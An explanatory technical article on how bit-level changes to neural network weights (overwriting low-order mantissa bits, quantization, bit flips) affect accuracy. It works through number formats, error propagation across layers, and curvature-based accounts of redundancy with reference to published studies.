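# Why neural networks tolerate changes to their weights, and what overwriting low-order bits does

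## How a weight is stored, and what changing one bit does to it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights and a large language model has billions, and a computer stores each one as a short string of bits. Those bits sometimes change because a memory chip develops a fault, an engineer rounds the weights to save space, or somebody writes other data over part of them. A trained network usually keeps working when a large share of its bits change, even though one wrong bit can break an ordinary program. But flipping a few bits in the wrong places can make the same network no more accurate than guessing. The way bits encode a number explains much of this behavior.

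### Weights, loss and accuracy

The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers as input. To compute each number of its output, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. In a classifier, the last layer has one output for each class, and the class with the largest output is the network's prediction.

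Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct labels in the training data. Experiments on tolerance mostly measure accuracy, a cruder number that gives the fraction of examples the network labels correctly. The loss responds to even the slightest change in a weight, but accuracy changes only when one output overtakes another, so every output can shift while accuracy stays the same. Accuracy can also stay the same when the network's answers change, so unchanged accuracy doesn't mean the network is unchanged. *Huff-LLM* (Yubeaton, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) points to compressed language models that got some questions newly wrong and others newly right while their average score held.

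### Three number formats

The float32 format is scientific notation in base two. One bit, S, is the sign. Eight exponent bits, read as a whole number E from 0 to 255, fix a power of two. The other 23 bits are the mantissa. Read as a whole number M, they fix how far along the value lies between that power of two and the next. The value is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2^23)

Subtracting 127 from E allows negative powers of two, so the format can represent small fractions. The lowest value of E is reserved for zero and extremely small numbers, and the highest for infinity and "not a number".

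Google Brain developed the bfloat16 format for machine learning. A bfloat16 number is the top 16 bits of a float32 number, which are the sign bit, the eight exponent bits and the first 7 mantissa bits. The formula for its value is the same, with 2^7 in place of 2^23. The format covers almost the same range as float32, but the gaps between neighbouring values are 65,536 times as large.

An 8-bit integer format has no exponent. Each weight is stored as a whole number q from −128 to 127, and a group of weights shares one scale s, so the weight's value is s × q. The top bit of q counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The scale is usually the largest magnitude in the group divided by 127, as in *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

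Quantization converts a network's weights from a finer format to a coarser one. It rounds each weight to the nearest value the coarser format can represent. For integer formats, this means dividing the weight by the scale factor s and rounding to the nearest integer.

### One weight, bit by bit

The weight 0.15625, for example, is 1.25 × 2^−3. In float32, its sign bit is 0, its exponent field is 124 (01111100 in binary), and its mantissa is 01 followed by twenty-one zeros, because 1.25 is a quarter of the way from 1 to 2. The last mantissa bit, called the least significant bit (LSB), is worth 2^−26, or about 0.000000015.

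Overwriting the lowest 8 bits with any values changes the weight by at most about 0.000004. Overwriting 16 bits changes it by at most 0.001, and overwriting 20 bits changes it by at most 0.016, a tenth of its size. Even overwriting all 23 mantissa bits, nearly three quarters of the stored bits, leaves the sign unchanged and the weight between 0.125 and 0.25, because the exponent sets that range.

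Flipping one of the other nine bits has a different effect. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.15625. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 124 into 252 and the weight into 1.25 × 2^125, about 5 × 10^37. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that position, and for nearly all of them a flip multiplies the value by 2^128. The exceptions include weights from 1 up to 2, which get the reserved exponent setting and become infinite or not a number. In two of the networks in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), over nine tenths of the single-bit errors that lowered accuracy by more than 10% were in the top exponent bit.

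In bfloat16 the same weight has only 7 mantissa bits, and flipping the lowest one changes the weight by about 0.001. Overwriting the lowest 4 bits in bfloat16 has roughly the same effect as overwriting the lowest 20 in float32, so a count of overwritten bits means little unless the format is also given.

### How large the overwriting error is

LSB substitution means replacing the k lowest-order bits of each weight with other data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes how to do this in a neural network by training it normally, cutting the data into k-bit pieces, and writing one piece into the lowest bits of each weight. Reading those bits recovers the data. A network with n weights can hold n × k bits.

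The resulting error has a simple distribution. Count in units of the last place, so that the LSB is worth 1. The k old bits spell out a whole number U between 0 and 2^k − 1, and the k new bits spell out another, V. The magnitude of the weight changes by V − U. If the new data look random, V is equally likely to be any number in that range. The same is roughly true of U across the weights of a trained network, because low mantissa bits are close to unpredictable (Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, put the compressible part of a weight in its exponent). The error is then the difference of two independent uniform variables. Its distribution is a triangle with its peak at zero, so small errors are likelier than large ones and the mean is zero. Each of the two variables has variance (4^k − 1)/12, the variances add, and the root-mean-square error comes to very nearly

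2^k / √6

or about 0.41 × 2^k. Every further overwritten bit doubles it. The zero mean is a property of the whole collection of weights and need not hold for any single one: the low bits of 0.15625 happen to be all zeros, so overwriting 20 of them can only push it up.

Setting the low bits to zero causes a larger root-mean-square error than filling them with random data. The error is now −U, and since the sign has its own bit, weights of either sign move toward zero. The average shift is half of 2^k and the root-mean-square error is 2^k / √3, which is √2 times the error for random data. Random errors also partly cancel when a layer adds up its products, while a shrinkage common to all the weights does not. The table gives both errors for float32 as percentages of the weight, averaged over weights whose mantissas are spread evenly.

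| Lowest bits replaced | Largest possible change | Typical (root-mean-square) change, random data | Average shrinkage, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.003% | 0.0009% | 0.001% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 22 | 50% | 14% | 16% |
| 23 | doubling or halving | about 30% | about 31% |

Experiments change the low bits in different ways, but the same arithmetic applies to all of them. Rounding k bits away to the nearest remaining value gives an error of 2^k / √12. Overwriting them with random data makes the error √2 times larger, or half a bit worse. Inverting all k bits gives 2^k / √3, another half a bit worse, because inversion changes every bit. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) estimates that inserted data change only about half. These differences are small compared with the number of bits involved,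 so a network that tolerates overwriting should also tolerate quantization that removes about as many bits. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) applies this by measuring how many low-order bits of a model are expendable and then quantizing the model.

### Proportional errors and fixed errors

The percentages in that table hold for float weights of any ordinary size. A float32 weight near 0.001 has a smaller exponent than a weight near 1, so its last bit is worth proportionally less, and overwriting 20 bits changes both weights by the same few percent. In an integer format, the LSB is worth one step of the shared scale, s, in every weight of the group, so flipping it changes a small weight by a larger percentage than a large one.

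Chen and colleagues calculate the error from rounding a weight. In an integer format with step s, the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, so its mean square is s²/12 regardless of the weight. In a float format with m mantissa bits, the step is proportional to the weight w, and the mean-square error averages w² / (24 × 4^m). In both formats, one more bit of precision halves the typical error.

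Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.508, so that s is 0.004. A weight of 0.15625 is then stored as q = 39, which represents 0.156. Overwriting its lowest 4 bits can change it to anything from 0.128 to 0.188. A weight of 0.5 would end up between 0.448 and 0.508, a small relative change, but a weight of 0.008 could end up anywhere from 0 to 0.06, which is more than seven times its original value. The possible relative error is greatest for small weights, and it grows as the largest weight in the group gets larger compared with the rest.

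Chen and colleagues measured that ratio, of the largest value to the root-mean-square one, in the weights, activations (the numbers passed between layers) and gradients of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The median was 6.2 when a whole channel, such as a row of a weight matrix, shared one scale, and 2.48 when only 32 values did. At those ratios, overwriting 4 of the 8 bits typically changes a weight by about 32% and 13% of a root-mean-square weight, respectively, while overwriting 4 bits of a float32 weight changes it by less than one part in a million. Most of this difference arises because quantization has already removed the bits that affected the value least.

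One advantage of integers is that flipping a single bit can change a weight by only a limited amount. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, chose 8-bit storage for part of their experiments for this reason. In the example above, the worst flip subtracts 128 steps and changes the weight from 0.156 to −0.356, which is a large error but far smaller than 10^37.

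### Spare precision and surplus weights

A network could survive such errors for two different reasons. Its weights may have spare precision, meaning bits finer than its task needs. Or it may be over-parameterised, meaning it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data or represent the function it has learned. Quantization takes advantage of spare precision by storing fewer bits per weight, while pruning removes surplus weights. The two are easy to confuse. Song and colleagues, for example, use "overprovisioning" to describe an accurate model that uses only a fraction of its raw capacity, which could mean either.

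Quantization gives the most direct evidence that weights are stored with more precision than networks need. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) rounded the weights of four networks to 8 bits and lost only about 0.1 to 0.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues trained language models with 8-bit integers in the main matrix multiplications, almost without loss. *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (2022) trained individual bits and found that only a few of the most significant ones contribute to high accuracy.

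Those models are all large, however, so their tolerance could come from surplus weights. Small models are a better test. Agrawal and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, to sort malware into ten families. It had 2,560 weights and the dataset had 15,356 samples, so it was hardly over-parameterised. Overwriting the lowest 22 bits of every weight did not reduce its accuracy; overwriting the 23rd as well reduced it by about 2%. Raghapur and Stamp tested an even smaller model, a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features and classifies by the sign of the total. It had 215 weights, one for each yes-or-no feature of an Android app, and identified malicious apps with 98.7% accuracy. When they inverted the low-order bits of every weight, accuracy began to fall only after more than 20 bits. A recurrent neural network with roughly 70,000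 weights, trained on the same data, kept its accuracy until 22 bits. Having some three hundred times as many weights therefore added at most a bit or two of tolerance per weight.

Raghapur and Stamp conclude instead that classical models have limited room for hidden data and that neural networks have much more because their parameters are redundant. Neural networks do have more room in total, since 70,000 weights hold more bits than 215 do, but their curves suggest that the spare precision per weight is about the same in both.

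The two models differed when the flipped bits were chosen to do the most damage. The 8-bit support vector machine fell from 98.7% to 57% after five flips. The recurrent network, attacked in a similar way, barely changed at first and then declined gradually to about 58%. Spare precision doesn't protect against an error in a high-order bit, and a model with 215 weights has few others to compensate for a bad one.

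## How small errors in many weights combine inside a network

Overwriting the lowest 16 bits of a float32 weight changes it by about 0.2%, and overwriting 20 bits changes it by about 3%. A network's output depends on sums of hundreds or thousands of products, and each sum feeds further sums in later layers. The errors in these sums can cancel or build up, depending largely on whether they are independent of one another.

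### One unit

A unit is the part of a layer that computes one output number. Before the nonlinear function, its value is

y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

Suppose overwriting turns each weight w_i into w_i (1 + e_i), where the e_i are independent, average zero and have a typical (root-mean-square) size e. The variances of independent errors add. If y is the sum of n products w_i x_i, each typically of size t, the typical error in y is therefore e × t × √n.

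Whether that error is large depends on the size of y. If the products have mixed signs, they partly cancel too, and y has a typical size of t × √n. The relative error of y is then about e, the same as for a single weight, whether the unit has ten inputs or 1,000. If the products all have the same sign, y is about n × t and its relative error falls to e / √n. With 1,000 inputs and 20 overwritten bits, a 3% error in each weight becomes a 0.1% error in y.

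It can also happen that the products almost cancel. Then y is close to zero and even a small error is large beside it. According to El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, the relative error of y is at most the largest relative error of any weight times

(|w_1 x_1| + … + |w_n x_n|) / |w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n|

This ratio is 1 when every product has the same sign. For random signs it is around √n, so the worst-case error of a unit with 1,000 inputs is about thirty times its typical error. The worst case requires the error in every weight to push y in the same direction, which almost never happens when the errors are independent. Errors in sums near zero also matter less than the ratio suggests, because their absolute error is no larger than in other units, and the next layer's sums are affected by absolute error, not relative error.

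### Errors that push the same way

Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the weights share, such as the 4.3% shrinkage from setting the lowest 20 bits to zero. The sum y then also shrinks by about 4.3%, however many inputs it has.

Shrinking every weight by the same proportion is often harmless for a different reason. ReLU, the common nonlinear function that sets negative sums to zero, preserves proportions, so if its input shrinks by 4.3%, its output does too. In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, shrinking every weight by 4.3% would leave the class scores after 50 layers at 11% of their old size but in the same order, so no label would change. Most networks also add a learned constant in each unit, and these constants don't shrink in step with the sums, so some labels can change.

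An error of fixed size is different. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived the expected squared error of y when every stored bit flips independently with probability p. For B-bit integer weights, counted in integer steps, it is

p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σ x_i² + p² × (Σ x_i (1 + 2w_i))²

The first term is scatter, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The second term comes from a shared drift, because random flips pull every weight toward −1/2 on average. This term can grow with the square of the number of inputs.

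The scatter comes almost entirely from the high-order bits. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit accounts for three quarters of it and the lowest four bits together for 0.4%. LSB substitution with random data is equivalent to flipping each of the lowest k bits with probability p = 1/2, and the same calculation again gives a typical error of 2^k / √6 per weight. The drift here depends on each weight's original low bits, which differ from weight to weight, so the drift doesn't build up with the square of the number of inputs.

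Bacellar and colleagues show that exponent flips account for most of the expected error in floating-point weights, while the error from mantissa flips stays bounded however many mantissa bits flip.

In integer formats, a bit flip in the scale that a layer's weights share changes all of them at once, and averaging can't remove the error. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights and one 32-bit scale, only about one random flip in 250,000 hits the scale.

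### What the bit-flip experiments measured

Bacellar and colleagues tested their formulas on small networks that classify handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, spoken keywords and machine sounds. They flipped bits at random and ran each setting about 100 times. Networks with 32-bit or 16-bit float weights did no better than guessing at a bit-error rate of around 1 in 100,000, while networks with one-bit weights stayed usable up to about 1 in 1,000. Networks with few connections tolerated more flipped bits than dense ones, and units with a step-shaped output tolerated more than ReLU units. The most tolerant networks used small tables of stored bits, which each unit looks up, instead of weights. With 10% of those bits flipped, they lost about 2% of accuracy.

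Wider networks failed at lower flip rates. With 1 bit in 100,000 flipped, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% accuracy on the digits, while one with 64 kept its accuracy. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to the shared drift, but the number of weights explains it better. The wide network has about 813,000 weights, so on average eight of them get a flipped top exponent bit. The narrow one has about 51,000 and averages about one such flip every two trials. The hidden units in both networks have the same 784 inputs, so widening the network lengthened only the output layer's sums. Deeper networks also failed at lower flip rates, and they had more bits that could flip.

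We can therefore learn a good deal about exponents from these experiments, but little about low-order bits, because errors in those bits were too small to show beside the others. The derivation is the useful part for understanding overwriting.

### From layer to layer

Overwriting the 16 low-order bits of each weight produces a typical error of 0.21% in a whole sum, and overwriting 20 produces 3.3%. These errors are slightly smaller than the average error per weight because, among weights between the same two powers of two, the larger ones have smaller relative errors and contribute more to the sum.

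Suppose each layer adds a new error of that size and passes on earlier errors unchanged. The squares of these errors add, so after 50 layers the total error is √50, or about 7, times the error from one layer. At the last layer, that gives an error of 1.5% for 16 overwritten bits and 24% for 20. This is a rough estimate that assumes the errors in different layers are independent. If they all pointed the same way, overwriting 20 bits would produce an error 167% as large as the signal.

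Layers don't have to pass errors on unchanged. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, describe the build-up with a recurrence,

R_next = G × R + Q

where R is the squared relative error that enters a layer, Q is the new error from that layer's own weights, and G is a gain. If G is below 1, the total levels off at Q / (1 − G) however deep the network is. If G is above 1, it grows exponentially. Applied to the two overwriting errors, the recurrence gives the following estimates after 50 layers.

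| Factor by which each layer multiplies an inherited error (√G) | 16 bits overwritten | 20 bits overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 24% |
| 1.05 | 7.5% | over 100% |
| 1.1 | 54% | over 100% |

Above 100%, the error is larger than the signal, so the exact figure is not meaningful. Over 50 layers, raising the factor from 1 to 1.05 does about as much harm as overwriting two more bits, and raising it to 1.1 does about as much as overwriting five more.

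Worst-case bounds are too loose to show how errors grow in real networks, which would be useless if errors grew as fast as the bounds allow. *LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds on rounding errors in deep networks grow exponentially with depth. The bound in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) multiplies an early error by 1 + K for every later block of layers, where K is the largest factor by which the block can multiply the difference between two inputs. With K = 0.5 and 50 blocks, the error is multiplied by about 600 million.

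### What the parts of a layer do to an error

ReLU hardly changes the relative error. It leaves positive sums and their errors unchanged and sets negative sums to zero, which removes their errors too, so signal and error shrink together. El arar and colleagues show that neither ReLU nor tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, enlarges a small relative error.

S-shaped functions can do better than that because they flatten at both ends, where even a large change in the input barely changes the output. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, studied networks built from noisy analogue hardware. They calculated that, in the simple case where all connections are equal, noise stops accumulating if the slope of the function stays at or below 1.

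Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, tested this by adding random noise to each unit's output in very small trained networks. One had a single hidden layer of 20 units with outputs between 0 and 1, and classified handwritten digits with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is a lot for a network with so few units to average over. In deeper networks, noise in the first hidden layer did more damage than noise in the last. Noise proportional to a unit's output did less damage than noise of fixed size, partly because multiplying noise by an output below 1 makes it smaller.

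Many networks also normalise the numbers passed between layers, rescaling them to a standard size. This completely removes shrinkage that all the numbers share, but it can't remove scatter, because rescaling multiplies signal and noise by the same factor.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only computes a correction to the input. The connection passes on an error from earlier layers at full size, and the block adds its own response to that error. The total error grows if the response is uncorrelated with the earlier error, but it can shrink if the response points in the opposite direction.

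### Signal and noise in different directions

The explanation of why a trained network would damp errors instead of merely passing them on goes back to Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They trained VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers, on small photographs in ten classes. Then they added random noise to the input of one layer. The noise was 10% as large overall as that input, and the relative error fell rapidly from layer to layer above it.

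The reason they give is geometric. A layer's inputs are a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The layer's weights stretch arrows in some directions much more than in others. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, while the signal in a trained network tends to lie along the strong ones. The layer multiplies the relative error by

(root-mean-square stretch over all directions) / (stretch along the signal)

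Suppose a layer with 100 inputs stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other 99 unchanged, so its root-mean-square stretch is 1.41. If noise is spread evenly across all directions and starts at 10% of the signal's size, it comes out at 1.4% when the signal lies along the stretched direction and 14% when the signal lies along any of the others.

Errors from overwriting should behave like this noise. They are independent from weight to weight, so the error in a layer's output points in a roughly random direction. This reasoning does not apply when someone chooses which bits to flip, because they can aim the error along the strong directions.

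Arora and colleagues found that training improved this alignment drastically, especially in the higher layers. They also trained two copies of another classifier, AlexNet, one on correct labels and one on shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the copy trained on shuffled labels had clearly worse alignment. The damping seems to come from learning regularities in the data. Surplus weights alone can't explain it, because both copies have the same number of weights.

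This experiment added noise at only one layer. Overwriting adds new errors in every layer, so damping can keep the total error low but can't bring it to zero.

### Measurements in language models

Quantized language models are the closest test because rounding also puts a small error into every weight. Zhou and colleagues measured R, G and Q in Qwen3 models with weights rounded to 3 bits. In the later layers, most of the error came from earlier layers. Iterating the recurrence with the measured values closely reproduced the observed build-up of error. In the middle layers, the smaller models amplified errors steadily, while the larger ones passed them on or damped them slightly. The larger models also added less new error per layer.

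Benchmark results followed the same pattern. At 4 bits, the model with 0.6 billion weights kept 71% of its above-chance performance and the model with 14 billion kept 98%. At 3 bits, the figures were 31% and 88%. At 2 bits, every model from 0.6 to 14 billion weights kept less than 10%, so a larger size lowers the precision at which performance collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse.

The harm also depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues split the new error in a layer into the size of the weight error, the strength of the signal, and how closely the weight error aligns with the numbers flowing through the layer. This alignment was higher on school mathematics problems than on ordinary text, so the same weight errors did more damage there.

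Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, looked for the cause of the damping. They rounded most weights of Qwen3-32B, which has 64 blocks, to a 4-bit float format. By their similarity measure, this changed the weights by 9 or 10%, which is more than overwriting the 21 low-order bits of float32 weights would and less than overwriting 22. If such errors simply added, the relative error after all 64 blocks would be about 75%. The measured error was about 15% in one comparison and 25% on average over three sets of text, and benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

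The same rounding in an untrained copy, with random weights, produced nearly the same error in the weights but a final relative error 6.7 times as large. In the trained model, the error that each block added tended to point opposite to the error already in its input. Over the first 48 blocks, this cancelled half of the squared error that the blocks added. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues removed the cancellation from blocks 17 to 48, the final error nearly tripled. Almost all of the effect came from how blocks respond to a disturbed input, not from the particular rounding errors, so it should apply to overwritten bits too. They don't explain why training produces it.

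The damping has limits. Looped transformers are language models that run the same blocks repeatedly. *LoopQuant* (2026) reports that when both the weights and activations of two such models were rounded to 4 bits in the conventional way, errors built up from pass to pass and exceeded 120% of the signal in some layers. One likely reason is that every pass uses the same rounded weights, so the errors of different passes are not independent.

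### The classification margin

Accuracy can stay the same despite an error of 15 or 25% in the last layer, because a predicted label changes only when another score overtakes the highest one. For that to happen, the errors in the scores have to be large enough to close the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest.

Suppose two scores are 9.0 and 6.0 and each is typically off by 5%. The error in their difference is about 0.54, and the margin of 3.0 is more than five times that, so the label is very unlikely to change. If the scores were 9.0 and 8.8, 5% errors would swap their order more than a third of the time. The share of labels that change is therefore roughly the share of examples whose margin is small compared with the error. This also helps explain why accuracy tends to hold steady and then drop within a few bits. Each further overwritten bit doubles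 the error, so two or three more bits are enough to raise it from below most margins to above them.

In language models, a second effect protects the highest scores. Chen, Beyer and colleagues found that rounding mainly rotated the model's final vector (a list of numbers), by about 12.5 degrees on average. The model scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing this vector with a fixed vector for that token. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation usually changes the angle to any particular vector very little. The angles to the token vectors changed by only 0.16 degrees on average, and the highest-ranked tokens had the smallest relative changes in score.

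The most likely next token still changed at 8 to 13% of positions, and the loss rose by 1 to 3%. Benchmark accuracy barely changed, probably because many of the swaps were between tokens with nearly equal probabilities, where the new choice may be as good as the old one. If each token had an independent 8% chance of changing, a 50-token answer would match the original word for word only about once in 65 attempts.

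## Why many different weight settings give nearly the same network

The weights of a network with a million weights can be treated as a point in a million-dimensional space, and overwriting their low-order bits moves the network to a nearby point. The network keeps its accuracy if it still computes almost the same function there. Such points are common because some changes to the weights have no effect on the function and many others have very little.

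### Changes that leave the function the same

Swapping two units in a hidden layer (any layer before the last), together with the weights that lead into and out of each, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of 64 hidden units therefore has 64!, or about 10^89, equivalent arrangements.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit doubles its output, so halving the weights out of it restores the original function. The same works for any other positive factor. With a tanh unit, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of it changes nothing. The attention layers of a language model allow a wider range of changes. They compare tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, called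 queries and keys, so applying an invertible matrix to the query weights has no effect if the key weights are changed to cancel it.

These symmetries explain little of the tolerance for random errors. Permuted copies of a network are usually far apart, so small errors don't move it from one copy to another (though deliberately permuting units scrambles any data stored in their weights). Rescaling lets the weights change without affecting the output, but only along one direction per hidden unit. The narrow digit classifier that Bacellar and colleagues tested has about 51,000 weights and 64 rescaling directions. If the errors in its weights are independent and equally large, on average only about 0.1% of the squared error lies along those directions. For the query and key weights of an attention layer with 512 inputs and queries of 64 numbers, the corresponding figure is about 6%.

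Surplus units let many more weights change without affecting the output. A ReLU unit whose sum is negative for every input always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights then have no effect, and its incoming weights can change as long as the sum stays negative. In the digit classifier, one inactive unit would free nearly 800 weights to change in this way. Permutations and rescalings don't cover these changes. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero whether (a, b) is (0, 0) or (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

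Duplicate units also make some weights redundant. If two units have the same incoming weights, they have the same output, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. One outgoing weight can rise by any amount without changing the network's output if the other falls by the same amount. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) points out that the pair acts as a single unit.

### How curvature sets the number of spare bits

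Moving the weights in most directions changes the loss, but only slightly. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Its diagonal entry h_ii is the curvature when only weight i changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, most of which combine many weights. According to *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), several earlier experiments on deep networks found that a large share of these eigenvalues are zero or close to it.

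The Hessian gives an estimate of the damage from small errors. Suppose each weight w_i changes by d_i. To second order, the loss changes by

Σ g_i d_i + ½ Σ h_ij d_i d_j

where g_i is the slope of the loss for weight i and the second sum runs over all pairs of weights. If the errors have zero mean, the first sum averages to zero, even if training stopped before the slopes reached zero. If the errors are also independent, the products d_i d_j average to zero whenever i and j differ. That leaves only the diagonal terms, so with v_i for the variance of the error in weight i,

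expected increase in loss ≈ ½ Σ h_ii v_i

Each additional bit overwritten in a weight doubles the typical error and so quadruples its variance. If two weights have the same last-place value but one has a quarter of the other's curvature, overwriting one more bit in the lower-curvature weight than in the other does the same expected damage. If it has a millionth of the curvature, about ten more bits can be overwritten for the same expected damage.

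In the same formula, if all the weights have the same error variance, the damage depends on the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. If 99% of the directions in a network became perfectly flat and the rest stayed the same, the expected damage would fall to a hundredth. Errors could then be ten times as large for the same damage, which allows 3.3 more overwritten bits per weight. Even extreme redundancy therefore adds only a few bits per weight. This fits the small difference that Raghapur and Stamp found between a linear model and a much larger network.

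The derivation doesn't hold when the low bits are set to zero, because the resulting errors don't average to zero, so the slopes and the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian can no longer be ignored.

### Pruning by curvature

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), used this expansion to decide which weights to delete. Deleting a weight w_i gives it an error of −w_i, so the predicted increase in the loss, which they call the weight's saliency, is ½ h_ii w_i². Deletions aren't random, so they had to assume that the off-diagonal terms were negligible. Computing those terms was impractical at the time because their network's Hessian had 6.5 million entries.

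The network read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. When weights were deleted in order of saliency, without retraining, the predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 30% of the weights were gone, after which the terms neglected in the prediction became important. With retraining, deleting about 60% of the weights caused almost no change in performance. Deleting the smallest weights first did clearly more damage than deleting by saliency, because the loss can have high curvature with respect to a small weight.

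Saliency also predicts the effect of overwriting. In a float format, the expected increase in loss is the sum of the saliencies times the squared relative error. Overwriting 20 bits of a float32 weight gives a squared relative error of about 0.1%, and overwriting 16 bits gives one 256 times smaller. Deletion and overwriting differ in scale, but if deleting a weight raises the loss only slightly, so does overwriting it.

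Le Cun and colleagues also found that loss can overstate the damage from removing weights. When they removed a whole layer from another network, and with it half of the weights, the squared error on new examples rose by 50%, but the share of misclassified digits fell.

### Describing a network in few bits

If a weight can change without harming the network's performance, a description of the network can leave out some of that weight's digits. Hinton and van Camp turned this idea into a training method in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). The method uses the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest total message when a sender transmits the model and then the corrections to its predictions.

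Their method adds random noise to each weight and adjusts the amount during training. A noisier weight takes fewer bits to describe but makes the predictions worse, so correcting them takes more bits. As long as the noise is small compared with the spread of the weights, doubling the noise on a weight shortens its description by about one bit.

Noise reduces the number of bits counted for a weight, even though the sender still has to transmit an exact value. Hinton and van Camp explain this with a "bits back" argument. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value within the noise. After decoding the correct outputs, the receiver can run the same learning algorithm, work out how much noise each weight had, and recover the random bits. Since the message also delivers these random bits, the sender can subtract them from the count. LSB substitution also uses the freedom to choose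 an exact value within the noise, but to carry a payload instead of random bits.

Combining this with the Hessian gives the best precision for each weight. Suppose the loss is the average length of the correction for one example. Over n examples, an error of variance v in a weight with curvature h then adds ½ n h v to the message, but it shortens the description of the weight by half the logarithm of v. The total is smallest when v = 1 / (n h). A weight with a quarter of the curvature can again have twice the error and needs one bit less. Four times as many training examples justify one more bit per weight.

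In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber train networks to find a flat minimum, which they define as a large connected region of weight settings with nearly constant error. They fit a box inside this region, whose side length for each weight is how far that weight can move. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is a constant minus the sum of the logarithms of these lengths, so doubling one length saves one bit. They note that other researchers had studied one of their two conditions for flatness as fault tolerance. On a simple noisy task, their method trained networks with 20 hidden units to use only one, so searching for a large box also identified the surplus units.

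### When the curvature is zero

The formula v = 1 / (n h) has no answer for a weight or direction with zero curvature, since it allows an infinite error. Real directions of this kind have limits that second derivatives can't detect. A model with two weights,

y = a b x

shows why. Suppose the correct function is y = x and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The mean squared error is then (ab − 1)². The perfect solutions aren't a single point. They form a curve, ab = 1, which includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1).

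At (1, 1), the Hessian has zero curvature in the direction that raises a and lowers b equally. Moving each weight by 0.1 in this direction gives (1.1, 0.9), where the loss is 0.0001. The loss is slightly above zero because the curve of solutions bends away from the straight line. Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.044, more than four hundred times as much.

Curvature doesn't capture the damage from random errors if the correct function is y = 0. The loss is then a²b², and the expected loss from random errors around a = b = 0 is the product of the two error variances, which is small but not zero. The Hessian formula gives zero because every second derivative is zero at that point.

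A Hessian is singular when it has a zero eigenvalue. In such cases, the volume of good weight settings is a more reliable guide than the Hessian. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. For an ordinary minimum, such as that of a² + b², these settings form a disc with area V(ε) = πε, so cutting ε to a hundredth of its value also cuts the area to a hundredth. Around the curve ab = 1, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the same cut leaves a tenth of the area.

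Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use this rate of shrinkage as a measure of a network's complexity. For small ε, the volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction and is often 1. Halving an already small ε adds about λ bits to the description, because the region it specifies becomes 2^λ times smaller. A lower λ therefore means more redundancy.

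| Loss near the minimum | Perfect settings | How the area shrinks with ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | one point | ε | 1 |
| (ab − 1)² | a curve | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
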